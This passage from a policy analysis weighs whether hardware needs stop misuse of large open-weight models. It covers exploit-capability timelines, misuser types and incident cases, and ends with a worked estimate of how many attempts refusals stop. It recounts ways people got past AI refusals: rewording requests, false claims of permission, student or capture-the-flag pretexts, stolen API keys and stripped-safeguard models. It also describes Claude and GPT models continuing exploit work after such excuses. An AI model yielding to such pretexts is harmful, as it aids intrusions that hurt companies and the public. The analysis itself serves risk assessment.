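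By October, Epoch had used GLM-5.3 to produce working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model built them from the code for security fixes, which Firefox's developers publish before users receive the update. If all that money went on tokens at Z.ai's prices, in the mix assumed for the agent workload, each exploit took about 84 million output tokens. One agent on a private node would need eleven days to generate that many. The second-hand Optane machine, at 3 tokens a second, would need most of a year, and users would have the update by then.

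The delay before open models match closed models' hacking skills is better documented. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the long simulated network attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

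UK AISI warns that this trend can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber ability. This suggests that the gap is no longer narrowing, though Epoch uses a different method.

All the open models the two institutes tested are far too large for a gaming card. The evidence for claims about smaller models is weaker. Osman says a model on a single 96 GB workstation card had reached the quality of Opus 4.5 by March 2026, but he names no test. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai didn't release until June, only matched Opus 4.5 on long attacks, though it was the strongest open model the institute had tested for hacking. Osman may be right about everyday coding, but a small model that feels as good as Opus 4.5 probably couldn't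 yet carry out the same attacks.

### A dated projection for exploit development

GLM-5.3's exploit skill is a useful ability to project, because it is recent, measured and dangerous. The smallest open model shown to have it has 753 billion parameters and came out on 25 August 2026. The wait for a smaller equivalent is

> months = months per halving × log₂(753 billion ÷ parameters that fit)

The fast rate is the densing law's 3.5 months per halving. The slow rate is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8 months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. The table applies the 8-month rate to the number of parameters and allows the same memory for attention state and overhead as Epoch did.

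| Hardware | Largest model that fits at 4 bits | Halvings needed | Fast rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 96 GB workstation card | About 160 billion parameters | 2.2 | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| One 32 GB gaming card | About 40 billion parameters | 4.2 | November 2027 | June 2029 |

The slow dates could be too early. Ho and colleagues measured training computation, and developers who need less of it can cut both the size of the model and the amount of training text. If they cut both equally, the number of parameters halves only every 16 months, and the date for the gaming card moves to April 2032.

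Epoch's lags, by contrast, suggest that a one-card equivalent of GLM-5.3 would arrive between August 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of early 2026, and one-card models trail that frontier by 6 to 12 months. These dates are probably too early, because the lags were measured mostly on short questions, while exploit development takes long sessions.

The fast rate deserves more weight than the slow one because coding ability has recently moved into small models faster than the densing law predicts, and GLM-5.3's gain came from training rather than size. Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027 and calls that conservative, though his company helps people run models locally. Someone judging GLM-5.3's release could reasonably assume that its hardware needs will keep its exploit skill from gaming-card owners until about the end of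 2027, with a fair chance of another year or more.

That would give defenders about 21 months between the first closed models with this skill and a version that runs on a gaming card. The hardware barrier accounts for about 15 of those months. People who can rent a node have had access to the skill since August.

An assessor can check the projection well before 2027 ends by running ExploitBench on new open models of up to 160 billion parameters. If one of them scores around 54 per cent by April 2027, the fast rate is holding. If the best still scores near GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, the dates based on the slow rate become more likely.

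## Judging which misusers the barrier stops

Gaming cards probably won't be able to run a model with GLM-5.3's exploit skill until about the end of 2027, but a misuser can rent a node or find a host for GLM-5.3 today. Whether the hardware barrier stops someone depends on whether their aim needs a large model, whether they could pay for the hardware, and what they would do after a refusal. The table gives a judgement for each of four kinds of misuser.

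| Misuser | Does the aim need a large model? | Could they pay for the hardware? | Likely response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person with little skill | Rarely for violence, more often for hacking | For some hours of rental | Reword the request, try another service or give up |
| Small violent group | Rarely | For rental, and sometimes for small linked machines | Reword the request or use simpler methods |
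| Profit-seeking criminal group | Not for most fraud, but often for new exploits | Yes, if it expects a profit | Use a stolen account or buy access from other criminals |
| State | For its most ambitious operations | Yes | Run its own copy |

### A lone person with little skill

Lone attackers have mostly asked AI about planning and explosives. In one case listed by the AI Incident Database (2026), prosecutors charged a teenager from Tira, Israel, over an attempted stabbing at a police station in March 2025. He had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. In the same database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosive devices for an attack in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

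GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing in May 2025. A month later, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. GNET says it is difficult to tell what difference AI made in such cases.

None of these plans obviously needed a model of K3's size. A small model on a gaming graphics card can write a manifesto, and people planned stabbings and built crude bombs long before chatbots existed. Releasing or withholding a large open-weight model would probably have made little difference to these plans.

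A large model can help more with hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the attacks from his working files, which he had left on a hacked server along with his CV. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled the gaps by finding exposed services, identifying likely flaws, writing exploit code and collecting data.

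He used two closed models through their developers' services, and refusals hardly slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request and stressed that he had permission to test the target, and the model continued to help. He therefore had no reason to look for another provider or to get a GPU and run a model himself.

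Uren thinks the same hacker could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. That is plausible for attacks on poorly defended companies but less likely for harder targets, since even GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's long simulated attack.

This hacker may also be unusual. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that unskilled people got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already used. Newcomers also valued the company and status that come with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot can't give. The forums are better evidence about typical beginners, while the Addis Ababa case shows what a persistent one can do. Someone who succeeds alone with an AI agent may never post on a forum, so the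 study could have missed others like him.

### A small violent group

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. This case, too, involved a hosted closed model.

Larger organisations have gone further. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* cites a Cambridge University project that interviewed Boko Haram militants. The militants said they had used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and to improve their tactics. The project also found that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. One member who learns how to get round a refusal can therefore teach the rest of the group, whereas a lone person has to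 work it out or find someone online who has.

Money wouldn't stop many such groups from using a large model. Renting a node that can run GLM-5.3 costs $34 to $55 an hour, and four linked DGX Sparks that could hold a 4-bit copy cost about $25,000. Once one member had set up the model, the others could use it as easily as ChatGPT. But a rental account leaves a payment record. Also, none of the uses above clearly requires such a capable model.

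### A profit-seeking criminal group

AI has changed crime most where volume matters more than skill. Hughes and colleagues found its main effects in bot farming, search-ranking manipulation, and the opening messages of romance scams and other frauds. A model that fits on one consumer GPU can write such messages, so K3's hardware needs don't protect the victims of these frauds.

For new exploits, however, no small open model has yet shown the skill that GLM-5.3 showed in producing Epoch's Firefox exploits. Those exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. A group that expected to make tens of thousands of dollars from one exploit would also have a reason to rent a node if hosts refused to help.

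Criminals have often made someone else pay instead. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that they steal API keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) exposed an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that a hijacker in Operation Bizarre Bazaar took over more than 30 of other people's models and made money from them.

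Someone with a stolen key can get past a know-your-customer check, because the provider checked the key's owner. Filters still work, since the host processes the same text whoever sends it. An unusual jump in the account's spending could also reveal the theft.

### A state

Hosts have also served hackers working for states, including in the clearest case involving an open-weight model. In 2025, Ukraine's cyber emergency team, CERT-UA, discovered malware that it named LAMEHUG. The attackers had emailed it to government authorities (The Hacker News, 2025). Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes it to APT28, a group that Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* links to Russian military intelligence.

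Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains how the malware worked:

1. The program guided the victim through making an image.
2. In the background, it sent fixed requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's service.
3. The model replied with Windows commands to gather details of the computer and copy the victim's documents into one folder.
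4. The program ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

Google had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before.

Hardware needs can't explain why APT28 used a hosting service rather than its own server. The model has 32 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it takes about 16 GB and fits on a gaming card. But the malware ran on victims' office computers, most of which couldn't have run the model. Requests to a well-known AI site also probably looked less suspicious than traffic to an unknown server.

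Google thinks APT28 used stolen access tokens, so an identity check on new customers would have missed the group. A host could have searched for the fixed requests and found every infected computer that sent one, but a host that stores no text can only search new traffic. The commands were also simple enough for APT28 to write itself, so refusing the requests would have done little to stop the theft.

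State hackers also use closed models, and some have made mistakes that harmed their operations. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, asked Google's Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used these to disrupt the campaign. The group had pretended to be a student working on a university project after Gemini refused some earlier requests. A hacking group linked to China got past a refusal by claiming to be playing capture-the-flag, a competition in which people practise hacking legally. It then used the same excuse in many later requests.

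A careful state can avoid such exposure by running K3 itself. Two H200 nodes cost about $740,000, which is little for an intelligence agency, and many states already have suitable servers. Ansari found no control adequate against a state in that position. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state-backed and criminal hackers are adopting systems of several AI agents working together. These systems benefit much more from fast private hardware than a few questions do.

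### Why private copies are missing from the record

The misusers in these cases used closed models, a hosted open model, or someone else's access. None of the cases involves a private copy of a node-sized open model.

The largest published count of violent cases comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. Its tracker lists over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, extremist violence or other mass violence in which someone used AI for practical help, according to an announcement republished by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause them. The published totals don't include a separate count of cases involving open-weight models. ICCT's narrower search found at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

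The record probably understates private use. OpenAI may notice someone planning an attack with ChatGPT, and investigators can ask it for records. If the attacker ran a model on their own machine, investigators have to find that machine and the conversations on it. In some cases nobody will know that the attacker used AI. Court cases also lag behind events by months or years, and the most capable open models are only a few months old.

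Even so, it is very unlikely that most misusers ran private copies. Investigators can discover misuse without a provider's help. Police regularly seize suspects' computers, and OALABS found the hacker in Addis Ababa through his files. Most of these misusers also got what they wanted from a mainstream service, so they had little reason to set up a private copy. That could change if mainstream services became stricter.

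### What a refused misuser can do

| Alternative | What it takes | Does a large model's hardware requirement stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Patience and a plausible excuse | No |
| Another provider | A new account | No |
| A host in a permissive country | A new account and a way to pay | No |
| Someone else's account | Stolen access | No |
| Someone else's machine | Finding one that holds a suitable model | Partly, because most exposed machines hold small models |
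| A smaller model | An ordinary gaming card | No, but the model may not be good enough |
| A private copy of the large model | A rented or bought node and some skill | Yes |

Hardware needs block only the last of these fully. For most people, the easiest next step is a different wording or a different website, and many systems are weak enough for that to work. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published tests of more than 130 AI systems, which it had sent hundreds of requests imitating people who organise terrorist activity. It failed 60 per cent of them, according to Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. Someone who tried three of those systems at random would have about a 94 per cent chance of reaching at least one that failed:

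> 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

The calculation shows why one strict provider achieves so little by itself, although a failing system won't necessarily answer a particular request, and some of the systems are less capable than K3.

Switching still takes time and effort, as police action against criminal services shows. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has shut down malware networks since 2024. Several came back quickly, including Bumblebee, a program for getting malware onto computers, which reappeared five months after police disrupted it, and a service called SystemBC, which returned within three. Customers of other dismantled services moved to Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords, until police shut that down too in November 2025. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals had to take time to rebuild their methods after each loss. Sellers also became more suspicious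 and tightened their rules about who could buy.

Refusals by AI hosts might have a similar effect if many hosts kept refusing the same people. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that existing guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm on the forums they studied. But a ban by one host is much weaker than a police takedown because it leaves the customer's tools and contacts intact.

### Whether someone will serve an altered model to everyone else

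Tech Against Terrorism's director argued in July 2026 that a model's size protects against misuse less than it seems to. He accepted that nobody could run a model like K3 on hardware at home, but called this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". In his view, once someone with enough hardware removes the model's refusals and hosts it in a permissive country, anyone with an account can use a leading model that never refuses.

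Each step of this is feasible. Researchers have already removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test of 27 models, two versions that third parties had stripped of safeguards complied with 89 and 100 per cent of harmful requests. Only one willing operator is needed, and a few hundred subscribers could cover the rent of a node.

A division of labour like this already exists in cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues describe how skilled criminals moved from selling hard-to-use tools to selling the finished service, so that customers no longer needed the skill. Google reported in 2025 that an underground market for AI tools was also maturing, with subscriptions and free versions that carry advertisements. This shows which tools criminals offer, but not how well they work or how many people use them. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals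 who used AI chose ordinary commercial products.

One reply to the director is that delay, cost and exposure would still put many people off. An illegal service has to find customers, and police can pose as customers. The operator can read everything customers type, and could keep it for blackmail or be working for the police. Somebody planning a murder may hesitate to describe it to an anonymous stranger. Fraudsters probably care less, since they already share suppliers with other criminals.

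Some terrorism researchers make a different objection, that violent groups prefer cheap, familiar and reliable tools. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with pocket timers made to remind drivers when their parking was about to run out. More recent attackers have used knives and vehicles. Despite decades of warnings about terrorist cyberattacks, nobody can confidently attribute a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. On this view, AI makes propaganda and research more efficient but changes little about what these groups can do.

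The director agrees with most of that history but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model on private hardware is also cheap, simple and reliable, and that no provider can observe its user or cut them off. That describes a small model on a gaming card well, but it fits K3 much less well. A private copy of K3 costs far more and takes more skill to run, and a copy that someone else serves isn't private. For now, hardware needs force most misusers to choose between secrecy and the ability of a leading model.

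History is also a weak guide to rare events. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Groups' past preferences suggest that few will attempt one, but they don't show that a group that did try would lack a suitable model.

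### A worked estimate

The number of attempts that a provider's refusal stops for good is a product of five shares:

> attempts stopped = attempts × share that need a large model × share of those that use a provider × share of those whose provider monitors × share of those it catches × share of those that cannot go elsewhere

Each share applies only to the attempts left after the previous step. The next table uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones. It starts with 100 attempts by unskilled individuals and 100 by an organised group, such as a capable criminal gang.

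| Step | Unskilled individuals | Attempts left | Organised group | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | — | 100 | — | 100 |
| Need a large model | 30% | 30 | 60% | 60 |
| Use a provider | 90% | 27 | 50% | 30 |
| Meet one that monitors | 60% | 16 | 30% | 9 |
| The provider catches them | 50% | 8 | 33% | 3 |
| Cannot go elsewhere | 75% | 6 | 20% | 0.6 |

The shares of misusers who use a host are lower than the 98 per cent assumed earlier for all users of a node-sized model, because misusers have more reason to avoid hosts. These shares imply that the rate of misuse by individuals is about 5 times as high among self-hosters as among hosted users, and that the rate of misuse by organised groups is about 50 times as high. Groups that use a host also face less monitoring, because they can compare hosts and pick a lax one.

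The 70 attempts by individuals that don't need a large model are irrelevant to a decision about releasing one. Of the 30 that do, hardware needs and refusals together stop about 6, or one in five. They stop about one in a hundred of the organised group's attempts that need a large model.

Hardware acts mainly at the last step, as a change to the estimate shows. Suppose that five in six of the individuals whom a provider catches can't find another host, and that nine in ten of those can't run a private copy. Together these give the 75 per cent in the table. Now suppose that K3 ran on any laptop:

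- **At the choice of provider:** if only 70 per cent still used a provider, and nothing else changed, the number stopped would fall from 6 to about 5.
- **After a refusal:** if only one in ten of those without another host were unable to run a private copy, and nothing else changed, the number would fall from 6 to below 1.

The hardware needs therefore matter because they leave a person whom providers refuse with no other way to use the model. In this estimate, they have no effect if no provider refuses anyone. Refusing someone who can run the model at home also achieves almost nothing.

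Halving any of the five shares halves the result, so the shares that could be furthest wrong matter most. The next table changes one share at a time for unskilled individuals, using ranges that are also judgements.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a large model | 30% | 5–60% | 1.0–12.2 |
| Use a provider | 90% | 70–99% | 4.7–6.7 |
| Meet one that monitors | 60% | 20–90% | 2.0–9.1 |
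| The provider catches them | 50% | 10–80% | 1.2–9.7 |
| Cannot go elsewhere | 75% | 10–90% | 0.8–7.3 |

The share of misusers who use a provider has the least effect on how many attempts refusals stop, although it is the easiest to estimate from usage data. The share who need a large model has the most effect, and it will shrink as small models improve. If it fell to 5 per cent, refusals would stop only about one attempt in a hundred.

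The figure of 75 per cent for those who cannot go elsewhere seems too high for a model like K3, which had several hosts on its first day, at least one of them without a filter. At 25 per cent, the number stopped falls to 2. But the estimate may also be too low, because it starts from attempts and so leaves out people whom the effort or the risk of exposure deters from trying.

If more hosts monitored their customers, the people they refused would probably have fewer alternatives, because there would be fewer lax hosts to move to. If every host monitored its customers and caught 80 per cent of misusers, and 90 per cent of those caught had no alternative, monitoring would stop 19 of the 30 attempts by individuals that need a large model. The same monitoring would stop only about 5 of the organised group's 60 attempts, because half of them never go through a host and most of the people caught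 could still run their own copy or use a stolen account.
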